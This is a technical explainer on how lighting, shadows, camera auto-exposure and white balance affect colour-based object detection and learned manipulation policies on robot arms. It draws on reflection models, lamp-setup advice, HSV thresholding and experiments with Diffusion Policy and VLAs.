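# Lighting, shadow and colour-constancy failures in robot perception for manipulation

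## How light, surfaces and cameras produce the image a robot sees

Many robots that manipulate objects (grasp, move or assemble them) use cameras to find them. A camera records only the light that reaches it, so an object's colour and brightness in the image depend on the lamps, the windows and the position of the robot's own arm as well as on the object. People rarely notice this because human vision largely compensates for the colour of the light, which is called colour constancy. A robot has this ability only if its designers build it in or it learns it from training data. Without it, a change of lighting can make the robot miss an object, reach for the wrong place or pick up the wrong thing.

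For example, a small robot arm on a table by a window uses an overhead camera to pick up a yellow block. At nine in the morning, the operator adjusts a colour rule until it selects only the block's pixels, and the arm picks up the block every time. By four on a winter afternoon, the daylight has faded and the ceiling lamps supply most of the light. The block has not moved and the software has not changed, but the block's pixels are now darker and closer to orange. Many of them fall outside the rule, so the arm either stays still or closes its gripper on one edge of the block.

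The thesis *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes the same problem in an orchard. Its pollinating robot at first detected flowers by colour. The developers had reason to expect this to work because the canopy contains few colours, the robot views it from the shaded side, and the machine carried about 400 watts of LED lamps per metre of canopy width. The robot found and sprayed flowers, but its colour settings needed retuning throughout the day, even when the developers smoothed the image or cleaned up the detected regions. Someone also had to watch the machine to know when to retune it. For indoor robot football, *ZJUNlict Extended Team Description Paper for RoboCup 2019* (2019) reports that the league's official vision software works properly only under fairly stable field lighting, and that people must reset the colour thresholds by hand when the lighting changes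 too much.

### What one pixel records

A lamp emits light at many wavelengths. A surface reflects some fraction of the light at each wavelength, and each of the camera's three channels (red, green and blue) responds more strongly to some wavelengths than to others. A pixel's value in one channel is the product of these three quantities, summed over the visible spectrum. For a matte surface under uniform light, the model in *Color Constancy by Reweighting Image Feature Maps* (2018) amounts to

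$$f_c(x) = m(x)\int I(\lambda)\,S(x,\lambda)\,\rho_c(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

where *x* is a position in the image, *c* is the channel and λ is the wavelength. *I* is the illuminant, meaning the light that falls on the scene; *S* is the reflectance of the surface; and ρ is the sensitivity of the sensor. The factor *m* covers geometry, such as the angle at which the light strikes the surface. Formulas of this kind describe raw sensor values, and *On Finding Gray Pixels* (2019) lists the conditions: a linear sensor, a corrected black level (the reading in complete darkness) and no saturated pixels.

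Illuminant and reflectance appear in the formula only as a product, so they cannot be separated using one pixel alone. A white card under yellowish light and a pale yellow card under white light can give the same three numbers. The problem is ill-posed, meaning that several answers fit the data equally well. Any method that recovers a surface's colour therefore needs more information, from other pixels, a reference object of known colour, or assumptions about what scenes usually contain.

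### The three-gain model

Engineers seldom work with the full integral. They assume instead that a change of light multiplies the red, green and blue values by three separate numbers, or gains:

$$(R', G', B') = (g_R R,\; g_G G,\; g_B B)$$

This is the von Kries model, which began as a theory of how the human eye adapts. The formula above shows that it would be exact if each channel responded to a single wavelength. The integral would then reduce to one product, and a new lamp would scale each channel by the ratio of new to old light at that wavelength, whatever the surface. Real colour filters pass a range of wavelengths, so the gains differ slightly between materials. The model is still a good approximation, and *Improving Color Constancy by Discounting the Variation of Camera Spectral Sensitivity* (2016) cites several earlier studies that support it. The same paper points out that the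 sensor's sensitivity also shifts the recorded colours, which is one reason a colour rule tuned on one camera can fail on another under identical lamps.

Suppose that in the morning the yellow block's linear sensor values for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 1, are (0.60, 0.48, 0.10). The warmer afternoon light multiplies these by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, giving (0.60, 0.38, 0.05). The ratio of red to green rises from 1.25 to about 1.6, which moves the pixel towards orange. An orange block could have produced the same values in the morning, so a rule loose enough to accept the yellow block in the afternoon would also have accepted that orange block in the morning.

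### Matte and shiny surfaces

The formula so far leaves out gloss. Light that enters a painted or plastic surface, scatters among the pigment and comes out again takes on the colour of the object; this is diffuse or body reflection. Some light bounces off the outer surface without entering, and this specular reflection forms highlights. The dichromatic reflection model, which goes back to Shafer (1984), in *Using Color to Separate Reflection Components*, adds the two together. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness*, write it as

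$$f_c(x) = m_b(x)\int I(\lambda)\,S(x,\lambda)\,\rho_c(\lambda)\,d\lambda \;+\; m_s(x)\int I(\lambda)\,\rho_c(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

The reflectance *S* is absent from the second term, so a highlight on the yellow block has the colour of the lamp and carries no information about whether the block is yellow or blue. The two factors, for body and surface reflection, depend on viewing angle, light direction and surface orientation, so a highlight shifts across an object when the camera or the lamp moves. Klinker, Shafer and Kanade's *Using a Color Reflection Model to Separate Highlights from Object Color* bases its analysis on dielectric materials such as plastic. The analysis suits toy blocks and pen barrels better than bare metal, where almost everything the camera records is surface reflection.

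### Adding lamps together

When two lamps light a scene, the image is the pixel-by-pixel sum, in linear sensor values, of the images each lamp would produce alone. This property, called the linearity of light transport, holds however complicated the scene is. *LAMP* (2026) uses it to save computation. It renders a scene once for each lamp, including shadows and light bouncing between objects, then scales and adds those images to produce any mixture of dimmed, brightened or switched-off lamps. Where the robot's arm casts a shadow by blocking one lamp, that lamp's direct contribution drops out of the sum and the other lamps' contributions remain.

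Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this property on a real robot in *RoboLight*. They enclosed an arm in light-blocking curtains with eight programmable lamps and recorded the same movements under different lighting. At the centre of the enclosure, the left lamp alone gave 73 lux and the right lamp alone 76, while the two together gave 144, about 3% below the sum. The rule applies to the light that lamps emit, but not to their control settings. With all eight lamps on, full red gave 172 lux and full blue gave 72, but purple, nominally full red plus full blue, gave only 95.

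Ordinary image files do not add in this way. Before a camera saves a JPEG or PNG, it usually applies gamma encoding, a curve that brightens dark tones. For the common sRGB format, *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) gives the curve as

$$y_{\text{sRGB}} = 1.055\,y^{1/2.4} - 0.055$$

for all but the darkest values, which follow a straight line. Let two lamps each contribute a linear value of 0.20 at some pixel. Each image alone stores 0.48, or 124 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Adding the files gives 248. The true picture with both lamps on has a linear value of 0.40, which the camera stores as 170. Multiplication comes through the curve better than addition does, since a gain on the linear value becomes roughly another, milder gain on the stored one. That is why a crude colour correction of a saved photograph can look passable while subtracting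 one saved photograph from another gives wrong answers. When Jin and colleagues averaged PNG images to imitate a mixture of lamps, the results deviated from the real frame, whereas mixtures that they computed from raw sensor data matched it closely.

Software can reverse the gamma curve, but it cannot reverse clipping, the loss of information when a pixel reaches the highest or lowest value the camera can record. Clipping also distorts colour. If the morning light on the yellow block doubles, the block's values should become (1.20, 0.96, 0.20), but the red channel stops at 1.00. The ratio of red to green falls from 1.25 to 1.04, and the block looks closer to lemon yellow although the colour of the light has not changed. At the dark end, small differences between channels are lost because the values are recorded as zero or hidden by noise.

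### Lux and colour temperature

Illuminance, one of two measurements that describe room light in most robot experiments, is the amount of visible light that falls on each unit of surface area, measured in lux. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) derives it by weighting the power at each wavelength by the sensitivity of the human eye (*illuminance*, 2020). The eye is most sensitive to green and much less so to blue, so a lux reading does not measure how much light a camera's blue channel receives, and two rooms with the same reading can produce quite different images. The weighting also helps explain why the lamps of Jin and colleagues measured 335 lux at full green and only 72 at full blue.

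Colour temperature describes the tint of whitish light as the temperature, in kelvin (K), at which an ideal glowing body would give off light of the same tint. Low values mean warm, yellowish light and high values mean cool, bluish light. CIE standard illuminant A is at the warm end, with the spectrum of a body at about 2,856 K, and the CIE daylight standard D65 is near 6,500 K. When light only approximately matches a glowing body, engineers use the temperature of the nearest match, called the correlated colour temperature. CIE's *correlated colour temperature* (2020) advises against using this number when the light is too far from any match, so it is not useful for a strongly green or purple lamp.

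Colour temperature and illuminance both change over the day in ordinary rooms with windows. Zeng, Soreze and colleagues (2023), in *Integrative Lighting Aimed at Patients with Psychiatric and Neurological Disorders*, logged the light in a Danish hospital room for 24 hours. The colour temperature rose above 5,000 K once daylight dominated, after eight in the morning, and fell to between 2,700 and 4,000 K in the evening and at night. They discarded the readings from early that morning because sunlight through a blue curtain had made them meaningless. In *Ambient light level varies with different locations and environmental conditions*, illuminance in a room with several large windows declined gradually from early morning to late afternoon, while rooms with a single artificial source showed no change. A robot arm by a window would therefore face more variation in light than one in a windowless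 room.

### Strength, colour and direction

Light can change in three ways, each of which alters a different part of the formula. When only its strength changes, all three gains are equal, so the ratios between the channels stay the same. A method that relies on these ratios can still work until pixels clip or become too dark to distinguish from noise. The camera's automatic exposure also compensates for much of the change.

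A change in the light's colour makes the three gains unequal. If one lamp, or a uniform mixture of lamps, lights the whole scene, the same gains apply everywhere, so a single estimate of the illuminant can be used to correct the entire image. Extreme lighting colours are hard to correct. Under a purely red lamp, a white table and a red cube both reflect only red light, and Jin and colleagues observed that an object can become nearly imperceptible when the light matches its colour.

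A change in the light's direction is harder to correct, because it alters the geometric factors differently at each pixel. One face of the block brightens while another darkens, highlights move, and shadows fall in new places. No single set of three gains applied to the whole image can undo this. *The Cube++ Illumination Estimation Dataset* (2020) notes that many colour-correction methods assume uniform illumination. A shadow violates that assumption because the light within it differs in both colour and brightness. Outdoors, a shaded surface loses the direct sun and receives mainly light from the sky, which is why *Spectral measurement of daylights and surface properties of natural objects in Japan* tracked the two conditions separately through the day. On a table between a cool window and a warm lamp, the arm's shadow can look bluish or yellowish depending on which source it blocks.

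Jin and colleagues divided their dataset the same way. Their robot stacked red, green and blue cubes under coloured light. It also hung a dark ring on a stand under light from the front, rear, left or right, and sorted silver objects with matte, glossy and metallic finishes at 140, 700 and 1,400 lux.

### Three ways to build the robot

The oldest of the designs in common use is a hand-coded colour pipeline, a chain of separate steps from image to object position. The arm in *Robot Manipulator Control with Inverse Kinematics PD-Pseudoinverse Jacobian and Forward Kinematics* (2021) is typical. Its software converts the image to HSV, which describes each colour by hue, saturation and value. It then selects the red pixels, those whose hue lies in a fixed range and whose saturation and value exceed a minimum, to form a mask. It filters out stray pixels, deletes any connected region smaller than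 100 pixels and computes the centre of what remains. If a change of light pushes so many of a block's pixels out of range that the region shrinks below 100 pixels, the software deletes it and the robot no longer detects the block. If only the pixels on the darker side are lost, the mask covers just the bright side and its centre is no longer the centre of the block.

A second design finds objects with a learned detector instead of a colour rule, but keeps conventional geometry and motion planning. Rangarajan and Bianchini (2026), in *Vision-Guided Reorientation and Color Sorting of Writing Utensils*, built one around an arm that costs roughly $200. A small neural network trained on 540 images draws a rotated box around each pen. The software projects the box's centre onto the known plane of the table and sends the arm there. A hand-written rule still decides each pen's colour, after discarding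 bright, washed-out pixels as probable glare. In 196 trials, the arm put 176 pens in the correct bin. One of the 20 failures was a wrong colour, and the rest were slipped or missed grasps.

In this design, a lighting error often shifts the grasp point. In Rangarajan and Bianchini's calibration, the focal length is about 985 pixels and the camera is some 580 mm above the table, so one pixel covers about 0.6 mm. If the detector extended the pen's bounding box over a 40-pixel strip of shadow, the centre of the box would move by 20 pixels and the gripper would close about 12 mm off target. The planner would still carry out the movement, because nothing in the coordinates marks them as wrong. Detectors can also miss an object entirely.

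The third design, an end-to-end policy, has no separate detector or planner. It is a learned model that maps camera images and the robot's joint positions directly to movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "pick up the yellow block", and usually builds on a model pretrained on large collections of images and text. These policies have no colour threshold for an operator to retune, and they need not produce a mask or object position for the operator to inspect. A lighting error shows up only as a wrong movement, such as a reach that ends beside the block, a gripper that closes too early or, with a written instruction, a grasp of the orange block instead of the yellow one.

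Jin and colleagues measured such errors in Diffusion Policy, a widely used policy that takes no written instruction. They had it stack cubes under its training light and under altered light, with 20 rollouts (scored attempts) per condition. When they halved the light from the right-hand lamps, the average distance between the red cube and where the policy closed the gripper grew from 12 to 27 mm. When they halved the blue component of the light, the error for the green cube grew from 13 to 22 mm. In most of the failures under changed light, the gripper closed without securing the cube, and the arm then moved to the stack without it.

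## Setting up the lights and the camera

Engineers usually start by limiting the light that enters from outside. They then add lamps stronger than the light that remains, placed to avoid glare and hard shadows. They adjust the camera last because its settings suit one particular lighting arrangement, and moving a lamp afterwards would mean readjusting them.

### Controlling the light in the room

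Ambient light comes from sources that weren't installed for the robot, such as windows and ceiling lamps. A3's *Machine Vision Lighting*, an overview from an automation trade association, warns that it can make even a carefully designed lighting system inconsistent. The simplest remedy is to block it with blinds, a hood over the table or curtains like those around Jin and colleagues' arm. *Depth Ranging Performance Evaluation and Improvement for RGB-D Cameras* (2020) reports that Gongal and colleagues, working in an orchard, kept daylight off the apples with an opaque tarpaulin and lit them with LEDs. It also describes a team that recorded maize plants at night. JHFoster's *A Practical Guide to Machine Vision Lighting* (2022) recommends an opaque housing to block sunlight, which is intense and covers the whole spectrum.

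The robot's own lamps must be much brighter than the ambient light, but the room does not have to be completely dark. If a lamp gives 400 lux on the table and a window adds between 0 and 200 lux over the day, the window raises the total by up to 50%. With a 2,000-lux lamp, the same window raises it by at most 10%, and the tint of the daylight affects the colours correspondingly less.

A strobe, or synchronised flash, improves this ratio further because it delivers all its light during a short exposure, while the amount of ambient light captured falls with the exposure time. Cutting the exposure from 10 milliseconds to 1 removes nine tenths of the ambient light from the image and none of the light from a 1-millisecond flash. *Autonomous Apple Fruitlet Sizing and Growth Rate Tracking using Computer Vision* (2022) shows similar-looking photographs taken by a flash stereo camera at midnight and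 at noon. *Erwin* (2026) describes a robot that looks for disease in apple trees and uses a flash for the same reason, as well as to reduce the effect of shadows. Flash does not remove all ambient variation, and some still showed in the images from a field robot in *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026), which carried 12 lamps around each pair of cameras.

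Software can subtract much of the remaining ambient light. Arad, Kurtser and colleagues (2019), in *Controlled Lighting and Illumination-Independent Target Detection for Real-Time Cost-Efficient Applications*, mounted a camera and 136 LEDs on a robot arm in a pepper greenhouse. The camera took one frame with the LEDs on and another with them off, and the software subtracted the second from the first. Because light adds linearly, the difference shows the scene as lit by the LEDs alone, provided that nothing moves between the frames and no pixel clips. The standard deviation of hue (on a scale from 0 to 1) among ripe-pepper pixels fell from 0.203 with flash alone to 0.045 with subtraction.

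Subtraction raised the share of peppers that a fixed colour rule found from 69% to 95%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 99% to 95%. Those figures count partly ripe peppers as correct. When Arad and colleagues counted them as errors, subtraction lowered the correct share from 82% to 65%, so the rule also detected more fruit that a harvester should leave alone. A learned detector scored about 84% on their measure of average precision with or without subtraction. Direct sun remained visible even at an exposure of 20 microseconds.

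### Placing the lamps and filtering the light

Glare appears wherever a shiny surface reflects a lamp straight into the lens. On a flat table, an engineer can work out where the reflection goes and move the lamp until its reflection misses the camera. A curved object always has some point that reflects the lamp into the lens, so the usual remedy is a large diffuse source, such as a panel behind a white sheet, which replaces a small clipped highlight with a broad, weaker one. Placing several lamps on different sides also makes the arm's shadow lighter. When the arm blocks one lamp, the shaded area loses half its direct light if there are two equal lamps and a quarter if there are four.

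The lamps must cover everything in the camera's view. *Design of a sensing module for a kiwifruit flower pollinator robot* (2020) reports a light bar 500 mm wide, the same width as the robot's spray unit. It was too narrow for the pair of cameras, so each image was dark along its outer side. The robot also had glare when its cameras faced the sun through thin foliage. If a lamp is mounted on the robot's hand, the brightness of an object changes as the hand approaches it, because the light from a small source falls off with the square of distance. When the hand descends from 400 mm to 200 mm above a block, the block receives about four times as much light. Arad and colleagues benefited from this fall-off because it left the neighbouring crop rows dark.

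Filters on the lens can block unwanted light that remains after the lamps and screens are in place. JHFoster gives the example of red LEDs combined with a filter that passes only light near 660 nanometres, which blocks most of the light from overhead fluorescent tubes. The camera then records brightness in one narrow band, so this suits a robot that finds parts by shape but not one that sorts them by colour. A polarising filter reduces glare. Vision Systems Design's *How to select lighting and optics for Vision Systems* describes engineers who put one in front of the lens because reflections from display glass were spoiling their inspection images. For plastic objects, adding a second polariser over the lamp, at right angles to the one on the lens, removes most highlights but also blocks well over half the light.

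### Exposure time, gain and flicker

Exposure time is how long the sensor collects light for each frame, and gain is how much the signal is amplified afterwards. *Camera Exposure Control for Robust Robot Vision with Noise-Aware Image Quality Assessment* (2019) explains that a long exposure blurs anything that moves and a high gain makes the image noisy. Brighter lamps allow both to be set lower. A common starting point is to fix the gain at its minimum and choose the longest exposure that neither clips the brightest useful surface nor blurs moving objects by more than one pixel.

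The formula for that second limit comes from strobe lighting. If the camera sees a width *W* across *N* pixels and the object crosses it at speed *v*, the longest acceptable pulse is

$$t_{\max} = \frac{W}{N\,v}$$

RoboticsTomorrow (2011) calculates the longest exposure that keeps motion blur within one pixel on a fast production line. For a one-inch view spanning 640 pixels and a part moving at 500 inches per second, the limit is 3.1 microseconds. Robot arms allow much longer exposures, about 1.6 milliseconds for a hand moving at 500 mm per second in a 500 mm view spanning 640 pixels. If the exposure is longer than that, an external camera blurs the moving arm but not a block at rest, whereas a wrist camera blurs the whole scene.

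Lamps that run directly on mains power brighten and dim twice per cycle, or 100 times a second on a 50 Hz supply and 120 times on 60 Hz. An exposure that covers a whole number of these pulses, such as 10 milliseconds or a multiple of it on 50 Hz, collects the same amount of light every time. Other exposure times can make brightness vary between frames, or cause bands across the image if the sensor reads out line by line. Most webcams have an anti-flicker setting (off, 50 Hz or 60 Hz). This setting cannot help with exposures shorter than one pulse, such as the 1.6 milliseconds above, which need lamps with a steady power supply or a strobe.

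Some scenes, such as a table half in sunlight, contain a wider range of brightness than any single exposure can capture. High-dynamic-range capture combines several exposures, using the short ones for the bright areas and the long ones for the dark areas. The robot vehicle in *Ambient awareness for agricultural robotic vehicles* (2021) took three exposures every 40 milliseconds. A hand moving at 250 mm per second travels up to 10 mm in that time, so its edges may not line up in the combined picture. The method is most useful for a still view before the arm moves.

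### How automatic exposure works

Most cameras can choose exposure and gain by themselves, using a feedback loop. The camera measures the brightness of a recent frame, compares it with a target and adjusts its settings to bring the next frames closer. Raspberry Pi's *Camera Algorithm and Tuning Guide*, written for the cameras of a popular small computer, gives the details. The software divides the image into regions and computes a weighted average

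$$Y = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *Y*ᵢ is the brightness of region *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. It then moves *Y* towards a target, about 0.16 in the guide's example file on a linear scale from 0 to 1. If the lamps dim and *Y* halves, the loop doubles the total exposure. It raises shutter time and gain in alternating steps, so a darker room brings both more blur and more noise. It also spreads the change over several frames to avoid sudden jumps.

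The auto-exposure loop is useful when the whole room changes, because it cancels most of the difference before any software processes the image. It causes trouble when only part of the view changes. Suppose the table averages 0.16 and a white gripper of brightness 0.64 moves in to fill a quarter of the view. The plain average rises to 0.28, so the camera cuts the exposure to 57% of its previous value, which darkens every pixel. Using the yellow block's morning values, its red channel falls from 0.60 to 0.34, or from 203 to 158 in a saved image. A colour rule with a minimum brightness of 180 would then lose the block as the gripper arrived to pick it up, even though the light on the block had not changed.

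A camera that meters by averages also tends to render any scene as mid-grey. The Linux kernel documentation's *Camera Control Reference* notes that this makes white or very bright scenes look grey and low in contrast. With a black mat, the camera may instead overexpose the objects on it. According to *Sequencer*, an image-sensor datasheet, saturated regions make the measured average too low, and recovery from overexposure can take longer than recovery from underexposure.

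Better metering reduces these effects. On newer Raspberry Pi hardware, the user can give each of 256 regions a weight from 0 to 15, where 0 makes the auto-exposure loop ignore the region. Setting zero weights along the arm's usual path and high weights on a bare patch of table would keep the gripper from changing the exposure. Delay is harder to remove. As *Bracketing Shows the Way* (2026) points out, the loop lags when light changes quickly because it reacts to a frame already taken. Some newer methods therefore predict the exposure the next frame will need.

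### How automatic white balance works

Automatic white balance adjusts the relative gains of the colour channels. Raspberry Pi's version holds a list of plausible illuminants, from warm lamps to daylight, with the red and blue gains that would make a grey card look grey under each. It averages the image into 192 regions, tries the gains for each illuminant in turn and scores how close the regions come to grey. Writing *r* for a region's ratio of red to green and *b* for its ratio of blue to green, the error for one region is

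$$(g_R\,r - 1)^2 + (g_B\,b - 1)^2$$

The software chooses the illuminant with the smallest total error, after accounting for which lights are likely at the current light level. A very bright scene is probably lit by daylight, and a dim one by indoor lamps.

The method works when much of the view is grey, and the guide lists large objects of one strong colour as a weakness. A cap on the error per region limits their effect. The simpler "grey world" method, which the same software uses when nobody has calibrated the camera, has no such cap and just makes the average of the image grey. For example, if a red bin with linear values of (0.60, 0.10, 0.10) comes to cover 30% of a view otherwise filled by a grey bench at 0.40 in all channels, the average becomes (0.46, 0.31, 0.31), so the camera multiplies red by 0.67. This turns the bench bluish green and lowers the yellow block's ratio of red to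 green from 1.25 to 0.84, which is closer to green than to yellow.

White balance also responds slowly. With the guide's default settings, the software recalculates the illuminant every ten frames and moves the white balance 5% of the remaining distance towards the new value each frame. At 30 frames per second, 90% of a change takes about 1.5 seconds. If the robot carries the red bin through the view, the block's colour in the image depends partly on where the bin was a second ago.

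An engineer can instead set the white balance manually. Many webcams accept a colour temperature, typically between 2,800 and 6,500 K, and others accept the red and blue gains directly. The engineer can adjust these until a grey card under the working lamps gives equal red, green and blue values. Software later in the pipeline can still correct the colours, except where a channel has clipped.

### An experiment with room light and automatic cameras

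In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) measured how much of a change in room light these loops fail to remove. The robot was an SO-101, a low-cost six-joint arm, with two ordinary USB cameras, one fixed in front and one on the wrist. It had to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds and ignore two red balls. Cowling trained two VLAs (SmolVLA and π0.5) and two non-VLA policies (ACT and Diffusion Policy) on the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux.

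Each policy made ten attempts in normal light and ten in low light, from the same ten ball positions, for a total of 80 rollouts. The workspace averaged 519 lux on the first day. On the second, with the lamps off and screens over the windows, it averaged 45. Success barely moved:

| Policy | Normal light (519 lux) | Low light (45 lux) |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| SmolVLA | 2/10 | 1/10 |
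| Diffusion Policy | 6/10 | 7/10 |
| π0.5 | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| All four | 20/40 | 19/40 |

The overall change was −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −23 to +19. Cowling estimates a 2.4% probability that the true drop is 20 points or more, but a 19% probability that it is 10 points or more.

The recorded video explains most of this. Mean brightness on the 0 to 255 scale fell from 161.3 to 155.9 on the front camera, which is 3%, and from 161.6 to 130.4 on the wrist camera, which is 19%. These are gamma-encoded values, so they understate the change in light. Cowling converted them with the common approximation that linear light is proportional to the stored value raised to the power 2.2:

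$$\left(\frac{155.9}{161.3}\right)^{2.2} \approx 0.93 \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{130.4}{161.6}\right)^{2.2} \approx 0.62$$

The low-light images therefore correspond to about 7% less linear light on the front camera and 38% less on the wrist camera, but a light meter at the two camera positions measured more than a tenfold fall. Applying the same formula in reverse suggests that cameras with locked settings would have recorded a mean brightness of about 55. Both cameras were on automatic exposure, which most likely compensated for the dimmer light. The images showed no sign of added motion blur, and the frame rate hardly changed. Noise may have increased, but video compression had removed any evidence of it.

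Front-camera images taken in low light had an average saturation of 0.103, close to the training images' 0.110. In normal light, at almost the same lux as the training recordings, saturation was 0.162 and the images were warmer. By this measure, the bright room was further from the training conditions than the dim one, a difference the lux readings did not show.

None of the four policies ever received a dark image, so the result is more about the cameras than the policies. Cowling had no comparison with locked exposure, and inferred the role of automatic exposure from the images and from camera settings read after the runs. The low-light condition also changed the source, colour and direction of the light, and it took place on a different day. Each block had only ten rollouts. An accidental repeat of one block again gave 7 successes out of 10, but the outcomes agreed at only 6 of the 10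 ball positions. SmolVLA had only two successes in normal light, so it had little room to get worse. The experiment did not include hard shadows, glare or light brighter than in training.

### Locked or automatic settings

Locked settings keep the relation between light and pixel values constant. Fixed colour thresholds and corrections calculated once from a colour chart both depend on this. With locked settings, a gripper or red bin entering the view changes only the pixels it covers and those its shadow or reflected light reaches. But changes in room light affect the image in full, and a large change clips the image or leaves it mostly noise. Automatic settings keep the image usable over a much wider range of light, as Cowling's cameras did, but they make each pixel depend on the rest of the scene and on what the camera saw in the last second or so.

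In *LEGS*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared locked and automatic camera settings on a humanoid robot. They trained three VLAs on synthetic images whose colours they had matched to the robot's head camera, using photographs of a 24-patch colour chart. The match held only for one state of the camera, so they locked it at an exposure of 10 milliseconds and a white balance of 3,000 K. On a task that involved walking, picking up an orange and placing it on a low table, the models succeeded in 23 of 60 rollouts with the camera locked and 18 of 60 with it on automatic. Chance could easily produce that gap (*p* = 0.41). Versions trained on a quarter of the data succeeded 17 times with the camera locked and 14 times on automatic, so the evidence for locking remains weak. The comparison also favoured the locked camera from the start, because Kim and colleagues had prepared their training images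 for it.

Under controlled lamps, a colour pipeline works better with exposure and white balance locked. In a room with windows and no blinds, a learned policy may do better with automatic exposure if its training data came from a camera in the same mode. A compromise that suits many benches is to let the automatic functions settle while the arm is parked out of view, then lock them until the next pause. Linux has a control that freezes exposure and white balance separately at their current values, and industrial cameras such as FLIR's offer a "Once" mode as well as a continuous one (FLIR, *Auto Algorithm Control*).

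Whichever mode the builder chooses, it should be the same when recording demonstrations and when running the robot. Cowling advises against correcting even a wrong setting after training, because the correction would shift the images away from the training data. The front camera's flicker filter, for example, was set to 60 Hz in Denmark, where the mains runs at 50 Hz. Such mistakes should be fixed before recording the first demonstration.

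Some cameras also return to their default settings when unplugged and reconnected. On Linux, `v4l2-ctl --list-ctrls` prints all the settings. A sensible routine is to save this output with every recording session and compare it with the current settings before every run, paying attention to exposure mode and time, gain, white balance, backlight compensation, focus, flicker filter and dynamic frame rate. Dynamic frame rate lets the camera lower its frame rate in dim light to allow longer exposures. It is off by default but was on in both of Cowling's cameras. A second check is to compare the brightness, saturation and colour balance of a few new frames with those of the training images, which would have caught the shift in Cowling's bright room.

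## Finding objects with fixed colour thresholds

Once the lamps and camera are set, the robot needs a rule for deciding which pixels belong to the object. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, a hand-set range of pixel values that count as the object. *Fast and Inexpensive Color Image Segmentation for Interactive Robots*, by Bruce, Balch and Veloso, showed that carefully programmed thresholding could run in real time on ordinary computers, and football robots used it for years.

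Builders of small robot arms still choose fixed colour thresholds. *Reproducible Vision-Guided 6-DOF Robotic Manipulator with a Mixed Stepper-Driver Architecture* (Perera, Priyadarshana and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm with about $1,500 of parts. The team first tried several versions of YOLO, a family of learned object detectors, but settled on a colour rule. It ran at a higher frame rate on their Raspberry Pi 5 and could find an object of any shape without a model trained for it.

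### From image to gripper position

Perera and colleagues' arm looks for red objects. Its software follows the standard sequence, first correcting the image for lens distortion and then converting each pixel from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is an angle on a circle of colours, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240. OpenCV, the open-source vision library that many of these robots use, halves the angle to fit it into one byte, so its hues run from 0 to 179 and its saturation and value from 0 to 255.

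Red lies at both ends of OpenCV's hue scale, which runs from 0 to 179, so a single range cannot cover it. The software makes one mask for hues from 0 to 10 and another for hues from 170 to 179, then keeps every pixel that is in either. The upper range is easy to forget. *Gesture controlled environment using sixth sense technology and its implementation in IoT* (Mohan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2020) tracks coloured markers with a wearable camera and lists red as 0 to 6 only. That range would miss a red with slightly more blue than green, such as RGB (0.60, 0.10, 0.13), which has a hue of 178.

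Copying ranges from a publication is also risky because they may contain errors. Mohan and colleagues' ranges for yellow and green appear to be swapped. *Robot Manipulator Control with Inverse Kinematics PD-Pseudoinverse Jacobian* (Agustian, Daratha and colleagues, 2021) puts blue at 90 to 120 degrees and green at 130 to 160, which does not match the usual colour circle.

A raw mask usually contains holes and stray specks. A median filter removes many of them by giving each pixel the majority value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Another common method is erosion followed by dilation, which strips a layer of pixels from every region, deleting the smallest ones, then adds a layer back to the rest. The software then groups touching pixels into regions and discards any that are too small. Simple pipelines keep only the largest remaining region, so they can select a larger red sleeve at the edge of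 the table instead of a red block in the middle.

The centre of the chosen region is the average position of its pixels. If *M*(*u*, *v*) is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, then

$$u_c = \frac{\sum u\,M(u,v)}{\sum M(u,v)}, \qquad v_c = \frac{\sum v\,M(u,v)}{\sum M(u,v)}$$

Every detected pixel counts equally towards the object's centre, so losing a strip on one side shifts the calculated centre towards the other. Agustian and colleagues' camera sees 500 mm of table across 640 pixels, or 0.78 mm per pixel. If a block 60 pixels wide loses a 20-pixel strip on its dim side, the centre moves by 10 pixels, or nearly 8 mm. They estimated a 94.46% probability that the arm's position error would stay below 12 mm, and the missing strip alone would cause an error about two thirds that size.

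The last step converts pixels to robot coordinates. Perera and colleagues matched points on the table to points in the image to calculate a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix **H** that maps one plane to another:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X' \\ Y' \\ W' \end{pmatrix} = \mathbf{H}\begin{pmatrix} u_c \\ v_c \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \frac{X'}{W'}, \quad Y = \frac{Y'}{W'}$$

Dividing by *W*′ accounts for perspective when the camera sees the table at an angle. A single ordinary camera does not measure depth, so the software uses the known height of the table as the third coordinate. An inverse kinematics calculation then converts the position into joint angles for the robot.

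### Why brightness cancels out of hue and saturation

HSV begins with the largest and smallest of a pixel's three channels. Their difference is the chroma, *C*:

$$V = \max(R,G,B), \qquad C = V - \min(R,G,B), \qquad S = \frac{C}{V}$$

$$H = 60^\circ \times \begin{cases} (G-B)/C & \text{if } V = R \\ 2 + (B-R)/C & \text{if } V = G \\ 4 + (R-G)/C & \text{if } V = B \end{cases}$$

If the result is negative, 360 degrees is added to it. When all three channels are equal, *C* is zero and hue is undefined, although software usually reports it as 0.

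Now multiply all three channels by the same positive number *k*, as a change in the strength of the light does. The largest channel is still the largest, so the same line of the hue formula applies. Both *V* and *C* become *k* times as large, and so does every difference between channels. Therefore

$$S' = \frac{kC}{kV} = S, \qquad \frac{kG-kB}{kC} = \frac{G-B}{C}$$

and likewise for the other two lines. Hue and saturation stay the same, and only value changes.

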